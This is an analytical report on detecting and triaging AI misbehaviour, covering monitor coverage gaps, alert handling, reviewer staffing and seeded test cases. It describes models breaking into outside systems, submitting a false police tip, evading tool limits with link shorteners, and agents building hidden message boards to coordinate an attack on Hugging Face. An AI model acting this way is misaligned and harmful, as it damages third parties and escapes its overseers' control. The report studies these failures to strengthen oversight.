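### Two searches for unauthorised access

In Anthropic's four cases of unauthorised access, neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the partner that built the hacking exercises, knew that the internet connection was open. The cases did not start with a reviewer dismissing an alert. By 30 July, Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations affected by the first incidents, and neither had noticed the intrusion. The search that uncovered the incidents began only because OpenAI had disclosed incidents of its own.

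Anthropic's first search covered 141,006 runs in which Claude could have had internet access. The company relied on an AI agent to search the transcripts because there were so many and it wanted to disclose quickly. The agent missed the batch containing the January incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into other organisations' systems after it was unable to abort its task. Staff came across the batch in August while collecting material for METR.

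The second search deliberately covered far more, including many evaluations unrelated to hacking and logs from training environments.

| | First search | Second search |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts | 141,006 | about 481 million |
| Sent to a second stage | not applicable | 9.2 million |
| First-stage flag rate | not applicable | 1.9% |
| Runs in serious incidents | 6 | 7 |
| Base rate of serious runs found | 1 in 23,501 | about 1 in 69 million |

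The base rates differ by a factor of almost 3,000 because the second search included so many transcripts in which a break-in was unlikely. The lower figure is the right one for planning a search of all transcripts, but a developer would learn little from it about how often its models attack real systems during hacking exercises.

The first stage cut the number of transcripts by a factor of about 52, but only one in 1.3 million of the remaining transcripts belonged to a serious incident. Reading those at ten minutes each would have taken people about 1.5 million hours, or roughly 770 years of full-time work. Claude did the second stage instead. Even if it had wrongly passed on only one in 1,000 transcripts, people would have had 9,200 false positives to read.

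The second search found the four known incidents again and nothing else as severe, which is reassuring, but four incidents are a small test of how many the search would catch. A search with only a 47% chance of detecting each incident independently would still have about a 5% chance of finding all four. Anthropic already knew about these incidents when it widened the search, so they were an easier test than an unfamiliar kind of failure would be.

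Better monitoring during the exercises would probably have helped more than better review afterwards. Anthropic found that its new monitors, which can block an action before it happens, reliably catch the behaviour in these incidents. A separate set of classifiers that screens autonomous actions in its products would have blocked two of the three main incidents.

Anthropic has had other gaps in coverage. About 133 million exchanges with contractors took place over eleven months without the usual biological filters. In April 2026, according to The Next Web, an outsider reported a separate problem on the same platforms, where contractors had exploited a flaw to get an access key and were using models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview. Anthropic closed the route within 90 minutes of learning about it, but it had been open undetected for several weeks.

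### A homicide tip marked as spam

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Its task was to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). It filled in the site's tip form and indicated that it might have information about the case.

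Police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later. They then found it in the website's records, where it had been marked as spam and not forwarded to police.

Two days after that, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which describes four kinds of unintended behaviour: running commands on a server through a basic software flaw, submitting a sensitive form, getting around a restriction on data that required a token or a fee, and using link-shortening services to evade the limits of a browsing tool. The company says the cases it has identified had minimal real-world effects and considers them significantly less severe than the break-ins.

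The spam label was correct for a homicide unit because the tip was worthless, and the label saved detectives from investigating it. But one success is weak evidence that the filter works well, since it might also discard real tips. The label also led everyone to overlook where the tip had come from. Likewise, PyPI's security systems protected its users by removing Mythos 5's malicious package, but Anthropic found the incident only through its own search.

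An outside organisation that rejects a message from an AI model may not tell the developer that the model is misbehaving, because it may not know that an AI model was involved or which company to contact. Developers therefore cannot count on complaints to reveal this kind of problem, particularly when the recipient's filter catches the message.

The 81 days cover both the time Anthropic took to discover the tip and the time it took to notify the police. Slow discovery would call for better monitoring, and slow notification would call for a faster procedure for reporting a case once someone has found it.

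### OpenAI's warnings before the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI's staff, by contrast, saw several warnings before its models attacked Hugging Face. METR's independent account, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), does not explain how staff handled these warnings. It excludes OpenAI's investigation process from its scope and concentrates on 7 to 13 July. Greenblatt (2026), one of the three investigators, notes in a post with the same title that the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards was also out of scope.

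METR reports that about 1,200 AI agents that should have been working separately exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that around 700 of them joined the attack. At one minute per item, reading them all would take nearly 1,200 hours. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and delegated much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable.

The dates of the alerts come from OpenAI's technical report. The agents were taking a hacking test called ExploitGym, and some of its tasks may have been impossible. They had no direct internet access, but they could download software through an internal service called Artifactory. Agents in earlier training runs had discovered that they could use Artifactory to leave one another notes and to reach the internet.

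| Date in 2026 | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July outage were still unaware of the board or its significance |
| 27 June | A security tool detected a port sweep, a search for open network connections | Responders traced it to ExploitGym and the message board; on-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
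| 5 July | Monitoring raised an alert after heavy agent activity had crashed Artifactory | Responders found that agents had administrator access, took the service offline and repaired it; hacking tests resumed on 7 July |
| 19 July | A security tool detected unusual calls to an identity system | Responders began stopping the tests and linked the activity to Hugging Face the next day |

The agents first ran their own commands on a Hugging Face server on 11 July, two weeks after the port-sweep alert. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken in. OpenAI, which did not yet know that its own models were responsible, contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data.

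The response to the 27 June alert is the clearest misjudgement in this sequence. The tool worked, and responders read the alert and correctly identified its source, but they let the run continue. Security analysts would recognise the port sweep as a possible benign trigger, since one is unsurprising during a hacking test. But the agents also used a software service to send messages and move around the network, and the test could not explain this because it required neither.

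Stopping the run that day might not have prevented the attack. OpenAI shut down the compromised service on 5 July, but after the repair, agents found another weakness and built a new message board. Preventing the attack probably required someone to recognise what the agents' communication meant. Responders knew about the earlier board on 27 June, but a week later its existence was not apparent to the leaders responsible for the response, because the information had not been passed on to them. The same thing happened at the vehicle-safety regulator.

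OpenAI's technical report says that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, while *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), which OpenAI published the same day, says they "should have". Both add that this is with the benefit of hindsight. The second also acknowledges that weaknesses in how the company responded to and escalated early signs of misalignment contributed to the incident.

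Monitoring coverage also had a large gap. OpenAI already used monitors that read models' reasoning on most of its internal coding agents and many of its training runs, but not on these evaluations. The company says its current monitors would have caught the initial activity and paged the security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate may be somewhat generous, because OpenAI improved the monitoring used in its investigation after it knew what had happened. A page would also have helped only if the person who received it had stopped the agents, which the on-call staff had not thought necessary in June.

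OpenAI has since changed the default. Its most severe monitoring alerts page staff at any hour, and responders are expected to pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive. OpenAI is also working on a way to stop evaluations automatically when nobody answers. Because uncertain responders stop the run under such a rule, a shortage of time leads to lost research rather than a missed incident.

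The effect of OpenAI's new 30-minute rule depends on what counts as a false positive. Responders on 27 June could have called the port sweep normal behaviour for a hacking test, and the rule would then have let them continue. Requiring them to confirm that every target was within the test's permitted boundaries would be safer. The port sweep alert also came from a conventional security tool, while OpenAI describes the rule in connection with its reasoning monitors.

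### A flag below the threshold for telling police

In what may be the case with the most serious consequences, OpenAI's reviewers examined a flagged account that was later tied to the shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and judged that it fell below the company's threshold for telling the police. The case involved possible misuse by a person, not a model acting against its developer's intentions, but the triage problem is similar.

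The later shooting does not by itself prove that the reviewers made a mistake. They may have misread the evidence, or they may have correctly applied a threshold that was too high. One way to tell is to give the same record and rule to other trained reviewers who do not know the outcome. If most of them also decide against telling the police, replacing or retraining the original reviewers would achieve little, and the company would need to reconsider the rule.

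A lower threshold for reporting accounts to police would burden other people. If a company reviewed 5,000 accounts a year for signs of violence, and one belonged to someone who would carry out an attack, reporting every account would send police 4,999 people who were not going to attack anyone. It would also move the backlog from the company to the police. Short of reporting every account, a company can require a second opinion before it closes an ambiguous case, or review the account again if the person returns.

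### What failed in each case

The table sorts these cases by the step that failed: observing the behaviour, flagging it, reading the flag in time, or judging it correctly. In several cases, more than one step failed.

| Case | Main failure | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's training environments | Misjudged | Reviewers dismissed correct flags; some other defects were never flagged |
| Three Claude break-ins found in July | Not observed | Nobody knew the internet was open, and automated reviews generally covered only a sample of transcripts |
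| Claude break-in of January | Not observed | The July search also left out the relevant transcripts |
| Contractor traffic without biological filters | Not observed | The same setting turned off the logging |
| False homicide tip | Not flagged in time | Nothing stopped the submission, and the police website filed it as spam |
| OpenAI's message board, late May | Not read in time | One team saw it, but its significance did not reach the leaders who could act |
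| OpenAI's port-sweep alert, 27 June | Misjudged | Responders found the source and let the run continue |
| Hugging Face attack, 11–13 July | Not observed | The reasoning monitors did not cover these evaluations |
| Account tied to Tumbler Ridge | Possibly misjudged | Reviewers placed it below the threshold for telling police |

The labels for the break-ins and the homicide tip are partly inferred. For example, if Anthropic's software had sampled one of the break-in transcripts and found nothing wrong, that case would belong under "not flagged".

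Several of these failures came from gaps in monitoring rather than reviewer fatigue. The January break-in and the unlogged contractor traffic produced no alerts, so hiring more reviewers would not have revealed them. Broader monitoring would have been needed, although it would also have produced more alerts for people to judge.

Fatigue could have played a part in the misjudged cases, but there is no direct evidence that it did. The training environments are the strongest candidate because defects were outpacing Anthropic's ability to deal with them. An apparently harmless explanation is at least as likely as tiredness or a long queue to have caused the misjudgment of the port-sweep alert. Neither Anthropic's August post nor OpenAI's technical report gives an error rate for reviewers, so it is impossible to compare their performance between busy and quiet weeks, or with that of the security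 analysts and nurses whom researchers have tested.

Misjudgement may also be more common than disclosed incidents suggest. A developer that discovers a gap in its monitoring can search its stored transcripts, as Anthropic did with 481 million of them. A wrongly dismissed flag is harder to find because its record looks the same as the record of a correctly dismissed one until someone reviews the case again.

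## Using AI models to sort reports before people see them

When an organisation receives more reports and alerts than its reviewers can read, it can have an AI model read every case first and pass on only some. The pressure to do this is growing. *Navigating the AI Wave* (Lee, 2026) reports that HackerOne's third quarter of 2026 was its busiest on record. A model can greatly reduce reviewers' work, but they may never see a serious case that it wrongly closes.

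### From first reading to decision

Elastic, a search and security software company, received over 1,390 reports through its HackerOne bounty program in the first half of 2026, more than in 2024 and 2025 combined. Elastic's *Agents vs. agents* describes how a Claude model now does the initial triage for about $2 a report. The same work used to take a senior engineer 30 to 60 minutes per report.

The model first extracts the reporter's claim: the product, the version, the type of flaw and the supposed damage. It then assesses whether the claim describes a real flaw or normal behaviour, which requires knowing how the product is meant to work. For instance, some of Elastic's products send requests to other servers by design, so a report that they do so is not enough to show a flaw. The model also assesses who could realistically carry out the attack and whether that person already has equivalent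 access. A model that reads transcripts for signs of misalignment needs similar information, such as which servers the agent had permission to contact.

AI models can help find duplicate reports. In *TianoForge* (2026), a system for triaging bugs in firmware (the software that starts a computer), a language model compares each new report with candidates from the archive and decides whether any of them describes the same issue. Bugcrowd uses a model to flag likely duplicates, but people check them.

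If a report looks plausible, Elastic's system can start a temporary copy of the product on an isolated machine and follow the reporter's steps. About half of these attempts confirm the finding. Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, who leads the company behind the AI hacking tool XBOW, advocates checking findings with fixed tests instead of a language model's judgment, according to NYU's *An AI-driven pen tester became a top bug hunter on HackerOne*. Such a test can show whether an attacker obtained a secret file, but not whether a model meant to deceive someone.

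After rating the severity, the system closes the case, queues it or escalates it. Elastic's model rejects about 70% of reports without trying to reproduce them. A separate AI reviewer assesses each report before reading the model's analysis. An engineer makes the final decision on every report, and receives both assessments if they fundamentally disagree. *TianoForge* instructs its model to treat doubtful reports as valid, but lets it reject a report that gives too little information to reproduce or investigate the bug. Many early reports of misaligned behaviour could be rejected for that reason.

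On 764 past reports, Elastic's system agreed with the human decision 85% of the time. If reviewers had rejected 70% of those reports, a program that rejected everything would have agreed with them 70% of the time. Elastic does not give the share of valid reports that its system rejects, which an organisation would need to know before letting the system close cases. Nobody can identify all of the system's mistakes until a person has judged every report, although Elastic writes that the other 15% of reports go straight to experts.

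### Dramatic reports and inflated severity

Models often overrate severity. In *Narratives Mislead*, Feng, Li and Zhang (2026) tested eight models on 240 bounty reports whose severity scores the vendor and reporter had agreed. The best prompting method assigned the correct level to 49.6% of reports, while always answering "medium" would have been right for 39.2%. Every prompting method overrated at least 45% of the reports. When the prompt included a worked example, no model recognised more than one of the 25 low-severity reports.

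Feng and colleagues trace the errors to the way people write reports. Bounties usually pay more for severe flaws, so reporters describe what a flaw could lead to, and the models treat these possible effects as demonstrated. The models also tend to assume the worst when a report leaves something out. One report showed that a user could change an account's email address without entering a password. A more advanced model inferred a complete account takeover, which the reporter had never claimed, and scored the flaw 6.1 out of 10. When the researchers rewrote the report to separate the claims from the observed effect, the score fell to 4.2.

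The eight models were older ones, such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, and the human ratings are an imperfect standard. Two published ratings disagreed on three of the four reports that the researchers examined closely. Still, inflated ratings would crowd the urgent queue, and a model that reacts to dramatic language could underrate an alignment problem that a user mentions only in passing.

### OpenAI's monitor of its coding agents

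OpenAI has used a model to narrow a huge number of transcripts to a small number for people to review. IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026) describes a monitor built on GPT-5.4 Thinking. Within 30 minutes of a session ending, the monitor reads it, including the agent's written reasoning and the commands it ran. The monitor then assigns the session a category and a severity level, and staff see only the sessions that look problematic.

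In five months, the monitor read tens of millions of sessions. About 1,000 triggered moderate-severity alerts, many of them deliberate tests by OpenAI staff. No real conversation reached the highest level, which is for conduct such as coherent scheming.

Over five months, or about 150 days, people received roughly seven alerts a day, or nine per working day. One person could handle that at half an hour per alert, but at four hours per alert it would take about five people. If there were 30 million sessions, the monitor raised one moderate alert for every 30,000. The monitor did not cover less than 0.1% of traffic, but at this scale 0.1% would be about 30,000 sessions.

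The monitor also flagged every case that employees had reported separately. That is reassuring, but it does not measure how many cases the monitor misses, because employees can report only what they notice. Suppose 100 sessions contain misconduct. In 40 of them the agent does something conspicuous, such as deleting a colleague's files, and in 60 it quietly misstates a result. If employees report 20 of the conspicuous cases, and the monitor catches all 40 but none of the others, the monitor will flag every case that employees reported while missing 60% of the misconduct.

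Even if employees reported a random selection of cases, the monitor could match 20 out of 20 reports and still miss up to about 14% of all cases, at 95% confidence. OpenAI acknowledges that it cannot yet confidently measure how often the monitor misses cases in real traffic. In a separate test, the monitor caught every attempt by an agent to sabotage code, but OpenAI says that test was easier than real use in several ways.

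### Learning why people reject reports

Most bounty reviewers want a model to remove invalid reports, but models often accept them. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *From Reviewers' Lens*, collected 9,942 published HackerOne reports. Reviewers had accepted 8,542 of them and rejected 1,400. The researchers asked GPT-5 and DeepSeek to classify reports as valid or invalid, and trained a smaller language model, RoBERTa, on four-fifths of the data. The table shows results for the remaining fifth, with an added row for a baseline that accepts every report.

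| Method | Overall accuracy | Valid reports recognised | Invalid reports recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 86% | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-5 | 82% | 91% | 28% |
| DeepSeek | 79% | 85% | 44% |
| Trained RoBERTa | 88% | 96% | 43% |

Accepting every report would have been more accurate than using GPT-5 to sort them. Some of GPT-5's mistakes involved plausible-looking reports about a product outside the bounty, and others involved reports whose evidence was in a screenshot or video.

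Zheng and colleagues then gave GPT-5 up to three similar past reports, with the reasons for any rejections. They tested this only on reports about leaked information. GPT-5 recognised 86% of invalid reports, up from 29%, and 89% of valid ones, up from 87%. Adding the vendor's list of eligible products to the past reports lowered overall accuracy from 88.5% to 80%.

Published reports are an unusual sample, since real queues often contain far more invalid ones. If 15% of 1,000 reports were valid, as at curl, GPT-5 would close 234 invalid reports and 13 valid ones at the rates in the table. Given past reports as examples, it would close 728 invalid reports and 16 valid ones, if the improved rates held for every kind of flaw. The examples would save three times as much work and lose only three more valid reports, but the model would still reject about one valid report in nine.

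A model that learns from past decisions can also repeat reviewers' mistakes. Zheng and colleagues compared 259 pairs of very similar reports with different outcomes. In 60% of the pairs, the reporter with the higher reputation got the better outcome, and in 25% the reporter with the lower reputation did. This may reflect favouritism, or differences in evidence or in the companies' policies. AI developers have a more direct reason for caution. Anthropic's reviewers wrongly dismissed some correct flags on training environments, and a model given those dismissals as examples could learn to do the same.

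### Attacks dismissed along with false alarms

Results from security operations centres depend heavily on the test. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026), GPT-5 correctly sorted 98 of 100 alerts in a set where half were real threats. On a smaller set, it dismissed all 30 false alarms but caught only four of the five real threats. Five threats are too few to estimate how often it would miss one.

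Models did much worse when they had to find the evidence themselves. In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1 judge 1,247 alerts, 225 of them from an attack, using tools to search recorded activity. They tried five ways of organising its work, and in each the model dismissed between 40% and 70% of the attack alerts. In one version, the model chose each search based on the results of the last. It dismissed 30% of attack alerts when at least one search returned records and 99% when none did, although an empty result can mean that the model searched in the wrong place. Asking the model to review its own decisions made the results worse. In one version, it corrected 16 mistakes but changed 79 correct answers to wrong ones.

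Tsegai and colleagues then built a system that divides the work among three agents. One investigates and commits to an answer, and another challenges that answer without seeing the first agent's private reasoning. A judge agent then decides or asks for more evidence, and it needs stronger grounds to dismiss an alert than to escalate it. The share of attack alerts missed fell to 3.1%, while the share of all alerts sent to analysts rose from between 8.5% and 14% to 18.4%.

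The improvement may not carry over to other networks. Escalating every alert from just two detection rules for web-server errors would have caught 220 of the 225 attack alerts (98%) with no false positives, slightly better than the new system. On an ordinary network, such errors often have harmless causes. The researchers also designed the system after studying failures on the same alerts.

A newer model also filtered out real attacks. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, Canale (2026) simulated a large company's systems and used Gemini 4 to filter alerts. False positives fell from 32.7 to 3.3 a day, but the filter also removed 12 of the 39 detected attacks from the analysts' queue.

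Training can make a model too ready to close cases. Canale rewarded a small model with 1 point for closing a false positive, 0.5 for sending an attack to review, and nothing for sending a false positive to review. The model lost 1 point for closing an attack. If p is the probability that an alert is an attack, closing it scores an average of (1 − p) − p, or 1 − 2p, and sending it to review scores 0.5p. Closing therefore scores higher whenever p is below 40%. In the earlier example of a $20 review and a $1 million miss, a review was worthwhile at a probability of one in 50,000.

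Before this training, the model closed 36% of alerts about kinds of attack it had never seen. Afterwards it closed between 43% and 86%, depending on the run. Canale considers the reward a plausible explanation for the increase but has not proved it. A heavier penalty for closing alerts about attacks gave mixed results.

### Randomised evidence from breast screening

The MASAI trial in Sweden provides much stronger evidence that AI can direct human attention safely. It randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported screening or to the standard method, in which two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, software gave each scan a risk score and marked suspicious areas. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that one radiologist read the scans with low and intermediate scores, and two read those with high scores.

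*Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90% of scans each went to a single radiologist. The AI group therefore needed about 1.1 readings per scan instead of two, or 45% fewer. This closely matches the 44.2% reduction in reading work given in *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, which is also the source of the detection rates below. The other results come from the trial's final analysis, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026).

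| Result | AI-supported | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Interval cancers are those diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports 82 in the AI group and 93 in the other group. The 12% difference could be chance, since the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. That range excludes an increase of more than 20%, which the trial was designed to rule out.

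A person still read every scan in the trial. A developer with tens of millions of transcripts cannot have people read them all, so it has to use a model to choose which ones go unread. Breast cancer is also easier to screen for because its categories are stable, whereas a new AI model may misbehave in ways that no monitor has been trained to recognise. Finally, follow-up reveals many of the cancers that screening missed, which let the researchers count them, but a model's deception may never be discovered.

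*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, distinguishes tasks such as finding abnormalities in images from open-ended reasoning, in which a doctor pieces together a diagnosis. Working out why an agent ignored a restriction is closer to open-ended reasoning, so MASAI's results may not apply to it.

### Reviewers who defer to the machine

A reviewer who sees a machine's rating first may accept it too readily. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* examines the wider problem of cognitive bias among radiologists who use AI to read breast images. Suppose a model wrongly rates one serious case in ten as minor. If reviewers read every case afresh and correct 80% of these errors, 2% of serious cases remain misrated. If they accept half of the model's ratings without checking and read the rest afresh, 6% remain misrated.

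Elastic found that early versions of its system copied a report's language without checking it in more than 30% of analyses. To prevent such anchoring, its AI reviewer now scores severity before seeing the first model's score. Elastic describes no similar protection for its engineers, who receive the full analysis and can approve or override it without looking at anything else. The company also plans to use their decisions to improve the system. If the engineers often defer to the system, it will partly learn from its own ratings, and it could agree with the engineers more often without becoming more accurate.

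The radiologists in MASAI could see the software's marks, and sensitivity did not fall. But another Swedish trial, ScreenTrustCAD, hid the AI results from the two radiologists who read each scan. Scans with a high enough AI score went to a joint discussion even if neither radiologist had flagged them. An intake team could likewise ask reviewers to record their own severity rating before they see the AI's. This takes longer, so it makes most sense for escalated cases, where a wrong rating does the most harm.

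### Errors shared between models

A monitor may also share the blind spots of the model it watches. OpenAI used one of its models to monitor its coding agents, which sometimes worked too hard to get around restrictions. If the monitor has a similar tendency, it may classify a forbidden workaround as sensible persistence. Anthropic found that some of its offline monitors would have missed its most serious incident of 2026.

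Running the same model several times gives limited protection. In Tsegai and colleagues' test, five approaches that all used GPT-4.1 missed the same 26 attack alerts. If their misses had been independent, all five would have missed at most about nine of the same alerts, based on multiplying their miss rates. The approaches were still useful together, since at least one of them escalated 88% of the attack alerts, while the best single approach escalated 60%.

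Cloudflare recommends finding software flaws with one model and checking them with an entirely different one. A developer could similarly run another company's model and ordinary security tools alongside its own monitor and escalate anything that any of them flags, though this would produce more false positives.

### Limiting what a model may close

A developer can also restrict which cases a model may close without human review. In Canale's recommended system, alerts with a risk score of at least 0.9 go straight to analysts, as do rare and severe signals. The model may close other alerts only if it states a confidence of at least 0.9. In three simulations, the detectors found 127 of 209 attacks, and 102 of those reached analysts regardless of the model's decision. Gemini 4 dismissed none of the other 25 and reduced false positives from 17.8 to 5.8 a day, but it dismissed four attacks in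 three new simulations.

A confidence rule works only if the model's stated confidence tracks its accuracy. Canale's small trained models gave 0.9 for every answer because their training examples always used that number, so the rule never stopped them from closing a case. Rules based on the type of case are less vulnerable to poor calibration. For instance, a developer could let a model close exact duplicates but require a person to read any report that involves tampering with a monitor.

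OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* advises customers to keep human approval for consequential actions. It warns that OpenAI's monitor can miss problems and flag legitimate activity, and that an agent may finish an action before the monitor detects it.

Even with these limits, people can't tell how many serious cases the model has closed unless they read a random sample of closed cases without seeing the model's reasons. Unlike employee reports, a random sample is as likely to include a subtle case as a conspicuous one. The sample also has to include transcripts that no monitor flagged, because a sample of closed alerts would leave out attacks that never produced an alert. Canale's system detected only 14 of 81 attacks of types that had not been used to tune it.

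## Staffing, checking and designing the review process

An intake process can lose a serious problem at several steps, and a model wrongly closing the case is only one way this happens. To know how many serious problems the process catches overall, a developer has to combine the losses at every step.

### One catch rate for the whole process

The catch rate is the share of all serious problems that the process finds in time to act. It is the product of four shares:

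catch rate = share observed × monitor sensitivity × share read in time × reviewer sensitivity

Each share is calculated only from the cases that remain after the previous step. For example, reviewer sensitivity is the number of serious cases that reviewers judge correctly divided by the number of serious cases they read.

Two hypothetical review designs both observe everything. One has a low alert threshold and overloaded, hasty reviewers, while the other has a higher threshold and fewer alerts.

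| | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Share observed | 100% | 100% |
| Monitor sensitivity | 95% | 80% |
| Share read in time | 60% | 100% |
| Reviewer sensitivity | 70% | 95% |
| Catch rate | 40% | 76% |

Extra staff would reverse the ranking only if they also made reviews more accurate. If the low-threshold team read every alert but still recognised only 70% of the serious cases it read, it would catch 67% of all serious cases. If its reviewers were as accurate as the other team's, it would catch more than that team once they read over 84% of the flagged serious cases in time, and it would catch 90% if they read them all. The ranking would also reverse if the high-threshold monitor's sensitivity fell below 42% while the low-threshold monitor's stayed at 95%, which could happen if a new kind of failure got middling scores.

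The 60% figure is based on reviewers reading alerts in the order they arrive. A team could instead sort its queue by score. Every alert above the high threshold is also above the low one, so if the team had time for all the high-scoring alerts, it would read at least 84% of the flagged serious cases. It would catch at least 56% even if its reviewers were hasty.

Gaps in monitoring can do as much damage as poor review. If the high-threshold developer recorded only half of its models' activity, its catch rate would fall to 38%, slightly below the overloaded team's. Late discovery does similar damage. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, reports that Anthropic detected its model's false homicide tip in late September, more than two months after the model sent it, and told police in early October. Most of the 81-day delay therefore came before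 anyone at Anthropic knew about the tip.

### How many reviewers a queue needs

The number of reviewers on duty follows from the daily work and the time each person has for it:

reviewers = (A × h × (1 + d)) / (H × u)

A is the number of alerts per day, h is the hours per review, and d is the share of alerts that get a second review. H is the productive hours each reviewer has per day, after meetings, training and breaks, and u is the target utilisation.

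First reviews of 40 alerts a day take 30 hours at 45 minutes each. If 20% of alerts get a second review of the same length, the total is 36 hours. A reviewer with five productive hours a day and a target utilisation of 80% supplies four hours a day, so the team needs nine people. Eight would be busy for 90% of their productive hours. Seven would have 35 hours for 36 hours of work, so the backlog would grow every day.

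The utilisation target is below 100% because waiting times rise steeply as utilisation approaches 100%. At the same utilisation, cases wait less time for a team that shares one queue than for a lone reviewer, because a long case occupies only one person while the others continue with the queue.

Keeping nine reviewers at work each weekday takes 11 employees, assuming each works 220 of the year's 260 weekdays after leave and sickness. Keeping one seat occupied at all hours takes about five people, because there are 8,760 hours in a year and someone who works 220 eight-hour shifts covers 1,760. Putting day staff on call at night is cheaper, but they would lose sleep if they were called often.

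Surges need separate planning. Suppose alerts rise to 60 a day, or 54 hours of work, for ten working days. The nine reviewers can manage 45 hours a day if they give up all their spare time, so they end the surge 90 hours behind and need another ten working days to catch up. Two colleagues borrowed from other teams would prevent the backlog if they already had the training and system access to start at once.

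An average review time can hide the longest cases. If one alert a week turns into a 40-hour investigation, it adds eight hours of work a day and the team needs two more reviewers. A developer that cannot hire can use the same formula to calculate how many alerts its current reviewers can handle. Under the same assumptions, six reviewers can handle about 26 alerts a day, so the developer should set the threshold to send them no more than that.

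### Federal practices and realistic drills

In October 2026, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, which sets out ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable AI agents. On readiness, it advises developers to set criteria and severity scores for incidents and near misses, run drills, and open channels for reports from affected outsiders. These measures affect reviewers' workload, but they include no staffing level, review deadline or acceptable miss rate. The agencies also list incident severity scores as an area for future work, so each developer has to devise its own scale for now.

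Other parts of the guidance would add work. Hoefer lists preserving evidence, reconstructing what agents did, finding root causes and writing after-action reports. A developer that adopts these practices should set aside staff time for them, or they will take time away from reviewing new alerts.

A drill can show whether the staffing plan works. CISA sent its own hackers against two critical infrastructure organisations at the same time, using the same methods. According to IntelFusions' *One SOC caught CISA's red team in 2 minutes. One never did* (2026), staff at one organisation caught the first malicious program and took affected machines off the network in 10, 2 and 20 minutes. At the other, thousands of false alarms hid the real ones and nobody responded, while the hackers read the security team's email to find out whether anyone had noticed them.

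The intruders still took over the Windows network at both organisations, despite a quick response to some alerts. One exercise at each organisation cannot establish a catch rate, but it can reveal a total failure, and it tests the monitor, the queue and the reviewers together.

### Planting known cases in the queue

Developers can test reviewers far more often with seeded test cases, which are known serious cases placed secretly in the queue. Airports have long done this with threat-image projection, in which software adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag. When the screener reports something suspicious, the software immediately shows whether it had added the item. If it did, the screener examines the bag again without the added image, so the test does not replace the real inspection. The idea predates airport screening, and Schwaninger and Wales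 trace it in *One year later* to a 1964 discussion of radar operators and industrial inspectors.

Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed about 1.2 million of these tests on 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They first asked how many tests it takes to tell good screeners from poor ones. They measured this by reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people rather than chance. About 100 tests per person gave a reliability of 0.7, which is enough for comparing groups. They recommend at least 0.8 before a score has consequences for an individual.

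More tests raise reliability according to the Spearman–Brown formula:

r₂ = (k × r₁) / (1 + (k − 1) × r₁)

where r₁ is the reliability of the original set of tests and r₂ that of a set k times as long. Doubling a set with a reliability of 0.7 raises it to 0.82.

The tests became less informative over time. In the last six months, it took 189 tests to reach a reliability of 0.7, up from about 100, probably because screeners were catching more than 90% of the images and differed less from one another. They may have become more skilled or learned to recognise the images. Buser and colleagues advise airports to replace the easiest images as the average detection rate approaches 90%.

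They also compared the scores with results from nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which auditors tried to smuggle real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners found 79% of these items. Screeners whose scores were one standard deviation above average had about 1.5 times the average odds of finding an item, or roughly an 85% chance. This is good evidence that scores on planted cases reflect how well screeners detect real items. But screeners scored higher on the planted images than in the covert tests, so a 90% score does not mean a screener would catch 90% of real threats.

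The difficulty of the case affected detection more than who reviewed it. The odds of detection were about one-eighth as high for the covert tests rated most complex as for those rated least complex. An AI developer that planted only blatant misconduct in its tests would therefore learn little about how reviewers handle subtle deception.

Planted cases could come from past incidents, with names and dates changed, or from new runs in which a current model misbehaves. Each should have a harmless counterpart that looks similar, so that false alarms are counted too. The airport data recorded only hits and misses on threats, so a reviewer who escalated everything would score 100%. Someone outside the review team also has to know which cases are planted, so that they can step in before an escalated one leads someone to shut down a real training run or notify a regulator.

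Planted cases also make reviewers see serious cases more often. The airport aimed to add a fake item to 2.9% of bags. In the earlier example, about one in 126 alerts at the strict setting was serious. If one alert in 30 were a planted case, the share of serious cases would rise roughly fivefold, to about 4%, which should counteract some of the prevalence effect.

### How many test cases are enough

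A team that catches 45 of 50 planted cases has a measured sensitivity of 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 78% to 97%. At the low end, the team would miss more than one serious case in five.

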